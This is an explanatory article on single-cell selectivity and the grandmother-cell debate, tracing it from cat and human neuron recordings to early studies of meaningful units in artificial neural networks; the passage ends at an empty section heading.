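# Single-unit selectivity and the grandmother-cell idea in interpreting artificial neural networks

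## Single cells, tuning and the grandmother-cell idea

Single-unit selectivity is the degree to which one element of a neural network, whether a cell in a brain or a unit in an artificial network, responds strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. Since the 1950s, neuroscientists have looked for the stimulus that makes a cell fire most and named the cell after it, as with "bug detectors" and "face cells". Researchers studying artificial neural networks adopted this way of describing units, and with it an old dispute. One side takes seriously the idea of a grandmother cell, a hypothetical cell that represents one specific person or object and nothing else. The other side holds that a person or object is represented by a pattern of activity over many cells, none of which represents it alone.

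If single units in an artificial network stand for things people can name, an interpreter can describe the network by listing what each unit is for. If they don't, such a list may be accurate in every entry and still explain very little.

### Recording one cell

A physiologist lowers a fine electrode into the brain until the tip is close enough to one cell to pick up its electrical impulses, or spikes, separately from those of its neighbours. The physiologist then varies the stimulus and counts the spikes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work at Harvard on the cat's visual cortex is the standard example. For *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), they recorded from forty anaesthetised cats while shining patterns of white light on a screen 1.5 metres away. They paralysed the animals to keep the eyes still, so that a given spot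 on the screen always fell on the same spot of the retina.

Hubel and Wiesel discovered by accident which patterns made cells in the cortex fire. The cells had stayed silent when shown round spots of light and dark. Then in 1958, after several hours on one cell, they inserted a glass slide with a black dot on it, and the cell began to fire. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, quotes Hubel as saying that it "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint line that the slide's straight edge cast across the retina, not to the dot, and it fired when the line had the right tilt.

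From then on, experimenters preferred to use a bar as the stimulus. *Beyond Rehabilitation of Acuity, Ocular Alignment, and Binocularity in Infantile Strabismus*, a review mainly about squint in infants, describes the procedure. The experimenter finds the cell's receptive field, the region of visual space where a stimulus changes the cell's firing, and flashes bars inside it at various angles. The experimenter then averages the spike counts over repeated flashes at each angle and plots the averages against the angle to get the cell's tuning curve.

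An invented cell shows what such a curve contains. Suppose its average rate, in spikes per second, is

r(θ) = 2 + 40 · exp(−(θ − 45)² / 450),

where θ is the angle of the bar in degrees. The cell fires at 42 spikes per second for a bar at 45 degrees, at about 26 for 30 or 60 degrees, at about 7 for 15 or 75, and hardly above its resting rate of 2 for a horizontal or vertical bar. The peak gives the preferred stimulus, and the narrower the curve, the more selective the cell.

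Calling this cell a 45-degree detector leaves out two things. First, 45 degrees is the peak only among the stimuli that were tried. If Hubel and Wiesel had shown only round spots, they would have dismissed the cell as unresponsive. Second, the firing rate alone doesn't identify the stimulus. A rate of 26 fits a bar at 30 degrees, a bar at 60 degrees, and quite possibly a fainter bar at 45. Telling these apart requires comparing several cells with different peaks, so even a cell with such clean tuning does not encode the angle on its own.

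### From bars to grandmothers

In the 1960s, the step from cells that respond to lines to cells that respond to a grandmother seemed natural because physiologists kept finding cells that responded to more complex patterns than they expected. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues at MIT reported that each of five classes of output cell in the frog's retina responded to its own pattern in space and time. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) recalled that he and the physiologist Keffer Hartline, who had both worked on the same cells, at first did not believe much of it. Hubel and Wiesel described a hierarchy in which cells at later stages respond to more specific shapes and do so over a wider range of positions.

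In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that the visual hierarchy ends in "gnostic units", single cells that respond to a face, a hand, an emotional expression or a place. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the proposal to Hubel and Wiesel's results, to experiments in which damage to the monkey's inferior temporal cortex impaired visual discrimination, and to patients who lost the ability to recognise one category of thing, such as faces, after damage to a particular brain area. Konorski inferred that gnostic units are grouped into "gnostic fields", one for each category, and predicted that destroying a field would impair recognition of its category. Hardly anyone took up the proposal for at least a decade, because the psychologists who cited the book cited its chapters on learning.

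The name came from a joke Lettvin told his MIT students about a neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who had located some 18,000 cells that responded only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed", seen from any side, in a photograph or a caricature. Akakhievitch removed these cells from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-dominated hero of Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*. Afterwards Portnoy remembered the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who had cooked them. Akakhievitch then moved on to grandmother cells. Gross dates the story to 1967 in his abstract and to about 1969 in his text. The later date is more likely, since Roth's novel came out in 1969.

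By the early 1970s the term had passed from laboratory talk into journals, and from there into textbooks, where, Gross writes, it often served as a straw man for authors who favoured codes spread over many cells. The straw man usually has one cell per grandmother, which neither Konorski nor Lettvin proposed. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* retells Lettvin's story with its 18,000 cells, but its title mentions only one. The easiest objection to the idea is that losing a cell or two would erase someone's concept of their grandmother, but this doesn't apply to what Konorski and Lettvin proposed, because many cells would do the same job.

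In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), the British vision neuroscientist Horace Barlow made a careful case for explaining perception through single cells, setting out five "speculative dogmas". The first is that the nervous system is best understood at the level of interactions between cells. The second is that the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active cells as it can. The third is that experience and development match each cell's trigger feature, the pattern that activates it, to patterns that recur in the input. The fourth is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level cells, each representing something about as complex as "the events symbolized by a word". The fifth is that a high firing rate means high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

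Barlow thought a grandmother cell inadequate, Gross reports, because no single cell could capture all the ways a percept varies. His own proposal fell between William James's "pontifical cell", to which consciousness attaches, and Charles Sherrington's reply, "a million-fold democracy" of cells. Barlow called his cells cardinals, after the clergy who rank below popes and are more numerous. He proposed that a handful of active cells represent a scene, roughly as a handful of words make up a sentence.

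Barlow's doctrine still gives single cells a great deal of weight, and its dogma about certainty seems the weakest point. The invented cell above fires at 26 spikes per second for a clear bar at 30 degrees, and it would be a mistake to read that rate as moderate confidence in a bar at 45 degrees. David Marr, who founded much of the computational study of vision, raised a different objection. In a passage that The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces, he agreed that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, but complained that Barlow had left out the computational theory, which explains what problem the cells are solving. Even a complete catalogue of tuning curves would not supply that theory.

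Evidence for the kind of cell Konorski proposed came around the same time from Gross's own laboratory, where he and his colleagues found cells in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex that fired selectively to hands and faces. Konorski took them as confirmation, but strictly they were not, because even the most selective face cells usually fire, more weakly, to a variety of faces. Gross concluded that a particular face probably corresponds to an ensemble of such cells. The later discovery of cells in the human brain that respond to one person across photographs and written names reopened the question.

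### Three ways to code eight objects

Suppose a brain has to tell eight objects apart using cells that are either on or off. A localist code gives each object its own cell, so it needs eight. A distributed code represents each object by a pattern over many cells, and each cell helps represent many objects. Three cells are just enough, since they have 2³ = 8 on-off patterns. A sparse code represents each object by a few active cells out of a larger number, such as two out of five.

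| Object | Localist: eight cells | Sparse: two of cells A–E | Distributed: three cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 1 | A, B | 000 |
| key | 2 | A, C | 001 |
| shoe | 3 | A, D | 010 |
| lamp | 4 | A, E | 011 |
| book | 5 | B, C | 100 |
| fork | 6 | B, D | 101 |
| ball | 7 | B, E | 110 |
| hat | 8 | C, D | 111 |

The distributed code needs the fewest cells, and the gap grows quickly. A hundred cells can code a hundred objects if each object has its own cell. If exactly five of the hundred are active at a time, they can form about 75 million patterns, and if any number can be active, they can form 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. However, the three-cell code has no spare patterns, so it represents the cup with three silent cells, which is also the pattern an empty table would produce.

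If one cell dies, a brain using the localist code loses one object and keeps the other seven intact. In the distributed code, losing the last cell makes the key's pattern the same as the cup's, the lamp's the same as the shoe's, the fork's the same as the book's and the hat's the same as the ball's, so every object can be confused with another. The sparse code does better than either. If A dies, the cup leaves only B active, the key only C, the shoe only D and the lamp only E. These patterns differ from one another and from all the intact pairs, so a brain that relearned its readout could still tell all eight objects apart. A localist code can get the same protection by keeping copies of each cell, though three copies of each take three times as many cells, and the surgeon in Lettvin's story found 18,000 copies.

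Showing two objects at once creates a different problem. Assume that a cell is on whenever either object would turn it on. In the localist code, the key and the shoe activate cells 2 and 3, and no other object activates those cells, so the pair is unambiguous. In the distributed code, the key (001) and the shoe (010) together produce 011, which the brain reads as a lamp. In the sparse code, the cup and the hat activate A, B, C and D. This pattern cannot be a single object, but it could also come from the key and the fork or from the shoe and the book.

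Activity is sparse in some parts of the brain. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador recorded from the auditory cortex of unanaesthetised animals and found that sounds typically drove fewer than 5% of the neurons to high firing rates at any instant. But the fact that few cells are active at once does not imply that any one of them has a single meaning. For example, cell A in the table belongs to a sparse code and responds to a cup, a key, a shoe and a lamp.

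The toy case also shows how testing too few objects can mislead an experimenter. Suppose a physiologist records from the distributed code but tests only a cup, a key, a shoe and a book. Each of the three cells fires for exactly one of these objects, so the physiologist reports a key cell, a shoe cell and a book cell, even though each cell also fires for some of the other four objects.

### The parts of an artificial network

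An artificial neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers, and a unit is one element of a layer. Each unit takes the numbers x₁, …, xₙ that come from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and passes the sum through a fixed function f. The result is the unit's activation:

a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A common choice is f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves the unit at zero unless the weighted sum is positive. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the network's final output is right on most of the training examples. A unit's activation is roughly analogous to a cell's firing rate, and one can draw a tuning curve for a unit in the same way.

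Networks that process images are often convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at each position in the image, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. Because all the activations in a map come from the same weights, researchers usually count the whole map as one unit and summarise it by its largest or average value.

A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer. If three units have activations (2, 5, 0), the direction with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. The direction (0, 1, 0) has the value 5, which is the second unit's activation, so a single unit is a direction with only one nonzero weight. Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input that the network represents, whether through a single unit or a combination of units. A layer can represent more features than it has units if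 the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Ablation means fixing a unit's activation, usually at zero, and running the network again to see what it can no longer do. Units in a network are much easier to study than cells in a brain. Hubel and Wiesel could record from a cell for several hours while showing the animal dozens of patterns. Anyone with a copy of a network can record every unit's response to a million images, remove one unit without damaging the others, and restore it afterwards.

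### Responding, representing and being used

In the joke about Akakhievitch and his patient Portnoy, the mother cells responded only to a mother, responded however she was presented, and left Portnoy with no concept of his mother once they were removed. These are three separate claims, but evidence for one is often presented as if it established the others.

If a unit in an image network is far more active on photographs of sheep than on anything else in a collection, a tuning curve is enough to show that it responds selectively to sheep. It is harder to establish that the unit represents sheep. Photographs of sheep tend to contain grass, so the experimenter should try a sheep on a beach, a meadow with no sheep in it, and perhaps a drawing of a sheep. The experimenter should also ask what information later layers can extract from the activation. Gross describes grandmother cells as a case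 of "labeled line" coding, in which a cell's meaning comes from its connections and not from the timing of its spikes. If that is right, the stimuli that excite a cell are only part of the evidence for what it represents.

The network uses the unit for sheep if its answers about sheep depend on that unit's activation, and testing this requires an intervention, such as ablating the unit. A unit could respond to every sheep and nothing else, but if all its outgoing weights were zero, ablating it would change nothing. Conversely, the last cell of the three-cell code isn't selective for any object, yet removing it would leave each of the eight objects with the same code as one other.

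Neuroscientists have argued over the same gap. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing*, looked at cells that responded to one category in a task of telling trees from other things, and found that leaving those cells out of the analysis did not change the categorisation. They added that they knew of no patient who had lost the ability to recognise just one highly familiar object. Both observations are evidence against the idea that recognition depends on such cells, but weaker evidence than they may seem. The analysis shows that the remaining cells carry enough information for the task, but not which cells the brain relies on. As for the patients, if thousands of grandmother cells are scattered among cells for other things, a stroke is unlikely to destroy all of them and spare the rest.

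## Concept cells in the human brain and what recordings of them show

Surgeons can sometimes treat epilepsy that drugs don't control by removing the piece of brain where the seizures begin. To find that piece, they leave electrodes deep in the patient's brain for a week or so and wait for seizures. During the wait, fine wires at the electrode tips can record single cells while the patient looks at pictures on a laptop. In these recordings, researchers found cells that respond to photographs and drawings of one person and to that person's written name. They now call them concept cells.

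### The 2005 recordings

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reported on 21 recording sessions with eight such patients. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and that people need to form new memories.

Each patient first saw an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects in a screening session, usually held in the morning. The researchers chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patient. They quickly worked out which pictures had made a cell respond, then showed the patient three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures. An average test session had 89 pictures, covering 14 individuals or objects. Each picture appeared six times, for one second, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained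 a human face. In 18 of the 21 sessions the researchers also showed written names.

The recordings contained 993 signals, 343 from single cells and 650 from small groups of cells whose spikes could not be separated. Both kinds are counted as cells below. A cell responded to a picture if, between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared, it fired at least two spikes and its firing rose more than five standard deviations above its resting level. By this standard, 132 cells responded to at least one picture, and these cells responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average.

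The researchers tested whether a cell responded to a person, rather than to one particular photograph, by measuring how well its spike count separated pictures of that person from all the others. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random picture of the person draws more spikes than a random picture of anything else. The area is 0.5 if the spike count doesn't separate the two groups at all and 1 if it separates them perfectly. They called a cell invariant if its area was larger than the areas for 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Fifty-one cells met this criterion: 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods.

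The best-known of these cells was in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures. It fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, with about five spikes each time, and was otherwise nearly silent. It did not fire for pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, Berry dressed as Catwoman (but not other Catwomen) and the letters of her name. The response to her name matters most because the name shares no visual features with her face. But only eight of the 132 responsive cells responded to both a person and that person's name, so the Halle Berry cell is an extreme case.

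In one recording, a small group of cells responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient believed that both buildings were the Sydney Opera House, so the cells may have followed that belief, but the two buildings also look alike. The cells' response to the words "Sydney Opera" is better evidence that they represented more than appearance.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found grandmother cells. Eight of their 51 invariant cells responded to two different people or things, and in a half-hour session researchers can test only a tiny fraction of what a patient knows. They also pointed out that they had found effective pictures faster than would be likely if each cell responded to only one person or thing.

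### How many things one cell responds to

In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned that suspicion into an estimate. A rough version of the argument takes two lines. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and each cell responds to exactly one of them. An average session had 42 cells and 88 pictures, so the expected number of cells whose one thing is among the pictures is

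42 × 88 / 10,000 ≈ 0.37.

Researchers would expect to find one such cell every three sessions, but they found about eight responsive cells per session. They didn't choose the pictures at random from what the patient knew, but their selection would have to be about twenty times better than random at finding responsive cells to explain the difference.

To get an estimate, let a be the fraction of all stimuli to which a cell responds. If a cell responds to s of S pictures, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density

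f(a | s) = (S + 1) · C(S, s) · aˢ(1 − a)ˢ⁻ˢ′, with the last exponent equal to S − s,

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures out of S. For a cell that responds to one picture in 100, this curve peaks at 1%. However, a true grandmother cell would give the same curve if its person happened to be in the set, so one cell settles very little. The cells that stay silent are just as informative. Waydo and colleagues therefore computed one curve per session, using how many cells responded to anything and how many pictures drew a response from any cell.

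Across 34 sessions, with 1,425 cells from 11 patients, the average estimate of a, the fraction of cells that respond to a typical picture, was 0.54%. With a looser threshold of three standard deviations it was 1.2%, and the researchers concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If the two medial temporal lobes have about a billion cells, then at 0.54% roughly five million of them respond to a typical picture. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 different objects, each cell responds to some 50 to 150 of them.

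These figures depend on several assumptions. Many cells near an electrode never fire during a session, so nobody counts them, and patients saw familiar things, which may draw more responses than unfamiliar ones. Both suggest that the true fraction is lower. But some of the silent cells may have nothing to do with recognising objects, and leaving out half of the unresponsive cells raises the estimate to 0.9%. The number of things each cell responds to also depends on what the cells are for. Waydo and colleagues acknowledged that if the cells only keep track of a few hundred currently familiar things, each might respond to just one or a few. Even then, millions of cells would respond to each thing.

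The assumption I would expect to matter most is that all cells have the same a.

 

If all cells were equally selective, the average session should have had about 16 responsive cells. It had eight, and those eight responded to nearly as many different pictures as the model predicted for 16, so some cells respond to far more things than others do.

In *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, Magyar and Collins (2014) fitted newer recordings and found that a model in which every cell responds to the same fraction of stimuli fits very badly. A model with two populations fits the hippocampal recordings well, with 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% responding to 0.1%. Assuming the same 10,000 to 30,000 objects, most cells would respond to 10 to 30 things each and a small minority to several hundred. Cells in that minority are also far more likely to respond in an experiment,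 so published examples are a poor guide to the typical cell.

### The dispute over the name

Whether concept cells are grandmother cells depends partly on how the term is defined. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that neuroscientists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly, and that single-cell recordings don't support the distributed codes common in psychological models. He treated a grandmother cell as the brain's version of a localist unit, which can respond to several things but represents only one. For example, in a model of reading with one unit per word, the unit for "dog" becomes partly active when the input is "dot", but it still represents only "dog".

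A localist can explain many awkward recordings by treating a cell's weaker responses as spillover. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, an article in favour of grandmother cells, cites a hippocampal cell that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. Bowers interprets this as an Oprah Winfrey cell, with the response to Goldberg as spillover.

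David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that Bowers had too narrow a view of distributed codes, which can be sparse, and that localists had not explained what gives a localist unit its meaning. The second objection seems stronger. If a cell can respond to Goldberg without representing her, localists need something besides its responses to determine what it represents. Otherwise, no recording could count against their theory. Bowers answered that year that grandmother cells, as he defines them, remain biologically plausible. *The Value of Failure in Science*, a history of the idea, treats plausibility as too weak a standard.

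In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), Quian Quiroga and Kreiman praised Bowers for bringing psychological models and recordings together, but argued for a sparse code that is not a grandmother-cell code. *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), which Quian Quiroga co-wrote, had already taken this position. The experimental method may also matter. In *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*, Valdez, Papesh and colleagues noted that the human recordings suggesting one cell per object came from experiments that showed each object many times.

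Testing one cell with many more stimuli would separate the views. If a patient could look at ten thousand things while the electrode stayed on the same cell, a localist should expect one clearly strongest response and weaker responses to related things. Fifty similarly strong responses to unrelated people and objects would be strong evidence against saying that the cell represents one particular person.

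When a concept cell responds to several related things, they must be related for that patient. The Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes a cell that responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. It also reviews experiments in which cells quickly began to respond to something new after the patient learned to associate it with something else, so what a cell responds to can change within a session.

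Silencing cells, even if it were possible in a patient, would help less than one might expect in telling whether they respond only to Aniston. Suppose five million cells respond to her, and each also responds to a hundred other things at random. Silencing them all would remove only about 0.54% of the cells that respond to any other person. The patient might lose the concept of Aniston and hardly anything else, just as if the cells responded only to her.

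Brain damage shows that concept cells aren't grandmother cells in the sense of Lettvin's joke, where removing the cells removed the concept. Surgeons removed much of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of a patient known as H.M.'s brain. He could no longer form new memories, but Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that he did about as well as healthy people on tests of perception and general knowledge. They think concept cells are building blocks for memories of events, with the details stored elsewhere in the cortex. They add that neighbouring cells usually respond to unrelated things, which doesn't fit Konorski's proposal that the cells for each category sit together in a field.

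A rival explanation is that these cells respond to visual features rather than concepts. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* reports on 3,173 cells in the human amygdala and hippocampus that each seem to fire for any object within a particular region of a space of visual features. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* describes building such a space from the activations of an artificial network. A cell of this kind could fire for many pictures of one actress simply because the pictures resemble each other.

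Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that a study of this type used a single trial per stimulus and a threshold of only two standard deviations, so many of its responses could be false positives. They also argue that the responses came too late to be part of visual perception, at 438 milliseconds for cells that responded to one identity. Responses to written names are harder for the visual account to explain, but only a few cells show them. The brain may well contain both visual cells and concept cells.

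### Cells with no clear preference

Localists and their critics both start from cells with an obvious preferred stimulus. Many cells don't have one, and an experimenter looking for concept cells would discard them, but they can still be useful. A cell has mixed selectivity if its response to a combination of things, such as the picture on the screen and the task, isn't just the sum of its responses to each.

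A task might have two pictures, A and B, and two rules. Under rule 1, the subject should press the button only for B, and under rule 2, only for A. This is an exclusive-or task because pressing is correct when either the picture is B or the rule is 2, but not both. Suppose cell P is on for picture B, cell Q is on for rule 2, and cell M has mixed selectivity.

| Picture | Rule | Press? | P | Q | M (spikes) |
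|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| A | 2 | yes | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 2 | no | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A simple readout takes a weighted sum of the cells' responses and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold t. With only P and Q, weighted p and q, the two "yes" rows require p > t and q > t, so p + q > 2t. The "no" rows require 0 ≤ t and p + q ≤ t, so p + q ≤ 2t, a contradiction. No choice of weights works, even though P and Q together identify every row.

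With M, the task is easy because the sum M/4 + Q/2 is 1.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 1.25 in the four rows, so a threshold of 2 always gives the right answer. There are 16 ways to sort four situations into "press" and "don't press". P and Q support 14 of them, and adding M gives all 16.

Yet M would look useless on an ordinary tuning curve for pictures, because it averages six spikes for A and six for B. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued that a population with many cells like M lets later cells read out many different answers from the same activity. They used recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing a memory task.

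Mixed selectivity also has a drawback. A readout of M may have to learn each combination of picture and rule separately, whereas a readout of P works under a new rule without further learning.

### Whether context changes the response

Studies of rats and monkeys have repeatedly found hippocampal cells whose responses change with the surroundings or the task. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, looked for the same effect in nine epilepsy patients. For each session, they chose two people or places that had activated a cell and wrote two short stories about each. In one story, the patient visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan, who compliments the patient's shirt. The patients learned the stories and then retold them.

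Of 737 recorded cells, 33 distinguished between the two identities while the patients were learning, and only one of the 33 also distinguished between the stories. None did during retelling, when the patients saw no picture of the person. A decoder using all the cells in a session got the identity right 84% of the time but the story right 46% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The people and places were already familiar to the patients, so cells might behave differently with new ones.

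Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found more influence from context in a larger sample of 3,109 cells from 16 patients. Patients read a question such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", saw two pictures in turn, and chose the one that better fitted the question. Of 597 cells that distinguished between the pictures, 524 showed no overall effect of the question, including one that fired for a biscuit whatever the question was. Another 127 cells responded to the question but not to the picture, including one that fired for every picture after "Older?".

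Only 50 cells responded to specific combinations, such as a train after "Brighter?", but about three would have done so by chance. These cells have mixed selectivity of the kind in the exclusive-or example, so it occurs in the human medial temporal lobe, though rarely.

The two studies' results disagree less than they appear to. In Bausch and colleagues' data, the firing of about 12% of the picture cells also varied with the question. If the true rate of such context-dependent cells were the same in the story experiment, a sample of 33 cells would include at most one about one time in twelve. The questions also changed what the patients had to do with each picture, while the stories changed only the context in which a person appeared.

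Representing pictures and questions in mostly separate cells seems to help with generalising. Bausch and colleagues trained a decoder to identify the question from cell activity during some pictures, and it was right 76% of the time on other pictures, against 20% by chance. But the patients still had to combine the two to answer, since a ring may cost more than a sofa but is smaller. They propose that picture cells and question cells become linked by firing together. During the experiment, picture cells in the entorhinal cortex came to fire about 40 milliseconds before question cells in the hippocampus, and this pattern continued afterwards. The evidence for this link is thin so far, because only six sessions had the right pair of cells, and three of them, from two patients, showed a significant effect.

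## The first meaningful units reported in artificial networks

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) brought the grandmother cell into machine learning by name. They cited the 2005 recordings from epilepsy patients and asked whether a network could learn a "grandmother neuron" from unlabelled pictures. They suggested that a baby might learn to group faces together just by seeing many of them, without guidance or rewards. At the time, engineers usually built face detectors from large collections of photographs in which people had marked the faces.

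Le and colleagues used the term "grandmother cell" more loosely than Lettvin had. A unit for faces in general, rather than for one person, is closer to the face cells that Gross found in monkeys. Later researchers kept the looser usage, and in artificial networks the term usually means a unit for a class such as cats.

### Faces and cats without labels

Le and colleagues took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. For each frame x, a layer computes a set of filter responses W₁ᵀx, and a second set of weights W₂ turns them back into an image. Training minimises the sum over all frames of

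‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²).

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, Hⱼ adds up the squared responses of a small group of neighbouring filters, so the penalty is low when only a few groups are active. Neither term refers to faces or cats. The researchers stacked three such stages, with a total of a billion adjustable weights, and trained them on 1,000 machines for three days.

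To look for a face unit, they ran the trained network on 37,000 test images, 13,026 of which showed faces. For each unit, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and recorded how accurately the best one separated faces from everything else. They repeated this for cat faces and human bodies, with new test images.

| Method | Faces | Cat faces | Human bodies |
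|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Best of 100,000 linear filters | 74.0% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

Each linear filter was a patch from the training images, scored by how closely a test image matched it. Choosing the best unit and threshold on the same images used to measure accuracy inflates the result, but probably not by much, because the same search in the untrained network was only one or two percentage points more accurate than always answering "no".

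The trained units were still poor detectors. The cat test had 10,000 cat faces among 28,409 images, so always answering "no" would produce 10,000 mistakes, and the cat unit made about 7,200. The face unit made about 6,800 mistakes on its 37,000 images. It was far from responding to all faces and nothing else, since that many mistakes would mean missing half the faces if all were misses, or responding to 28% of the other images if all were false alarms.

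Le and colleagues also looked at the 48 test images that excited the face unit most, and generated an input by optimization to excite it further. Both the images and the generated input showed faces. The unit kept responding when they shifted, resized or rotated a small set of faces. In the most informative check, they removed every training frame in which a standard face detector found a face. The best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best linear filter, so the face unit owed its selectivity to the faces in the videos. These tests don't show whether the network needed the unit to reconstruct its frames.

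### Objects in networks trained on labelled photographs

By 2014 much of the research had moved to convolutional networks trained on labelled photographs. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, cited the cat unit as an example of their field's interest in grandmother cells, and objected to inferring such cells from the images that excite a unit most. They counted a unit as a grandmother cell for cats only if it fired strongly for all cats and for nothing else. A unit whose ten most exciting images all show cats may still respond weakly to most other cats.

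They measured this with average precision, which an invented example makes concrete. Suppose a collection has 100 pictures, ten of them of cats, and a researcher ranks the pictures by how strongly they activate a unit. Cats take the first five places, and the other five cats come 20th, 40th, 60th, 80th and 100th. Anyone who looks only at the top five would call this a cat unit. Precision at a given rank is the fraction of pictures down to that rank that show cats, and average precision is the mean of this fraction over the ranks where a cat appears:

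(5 × 1 + 6/20 + 7/40 + 8/60 + 9/80 + 10/100) / 10 ≈ 0.58.

A grandmother-cell unit would score 1.

Agrawal and colleagues applied the test to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They used pictures from 20 other classes, cropped to the object so that a unit couldn't score well by responding to the background. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a unit resembling a grandmother cell.

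They also asked how many units it takes to recognise each class. For each class they trained a linear classifier on all 256 units, ranked the units by the size of their weights, and retrained the classifier on only the top few. Reaching half of the full classifier's performance took one unit for people, two for cats and 25 for sofas. Reaching 90% took 15 units for people and 100 each for sofas and cows. It took 20 for cats, even though cats had a unit of their own. The true minimums could be lower, because the units with the largest weights aren't necessarily the best small set.

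Agrawal and colleagues offered a second, weaker argument for a distributed code. They compared the 50 most useful units for each class and found little overlap between classes. But a localist code would have no overlap at all, so this result on its own supports a localist code, if anything.

The classes in these experiments were close to the ones the network had learned from labels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found units that responded selectively to objects nobody had labelled. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and the other on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookshops. They chose scenes because a scene has parts with obvious names, such as the bed in a bedroom, whereas it is hard to say which parts of a face a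 network should pick out.

The researchers first tested what the scene network relied on, using a method similar to Keiji Tanaka's for studying cells in the inferior temporal cortex. They removed pieces of a photograph one at a time, each time choosing the piece whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of bedrooms and the bookcase in 96% of bookshops, while the wall remained in only 28% of bedrooms. The network clearly used objects, but this doesn't show that it had a unit for each one.

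Zhou and colleagues looked for what each unit responded to by making about 5,000 copies of a photograph, each with a small random patch in a different place, and recording where the patch changed the unit's activation most. They then showed online workers the relevant regions of the 60 images that activated the unit most. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. The researchers accepted the theme if more than 75% of the images fitted.

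In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Of these, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each preferring a different type. The scene network had more object units than the network trained on objects. The number of units for an object correlated only moderately with how often it appeared in scenes (0.54), but strongly with how many kinds of scene it was the best clue to (0.84). Training on scenes seems to favour detectors for objects that help tell scenes apart.

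A theme shared by 60 top images is the kind of evidence that Agrawal and colleagues had criticised. Zhou and colleagues also checked their units against scenes in which people had outlined every object, and many units did well. But Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that units labelled object detectors in several later networks missed many examples of their object or responded to many other things. A unit can still matter to a network without being a reliable detector. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe a later experiment on another scene network, in which removing one "snow" unit cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

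### Units that follow a text

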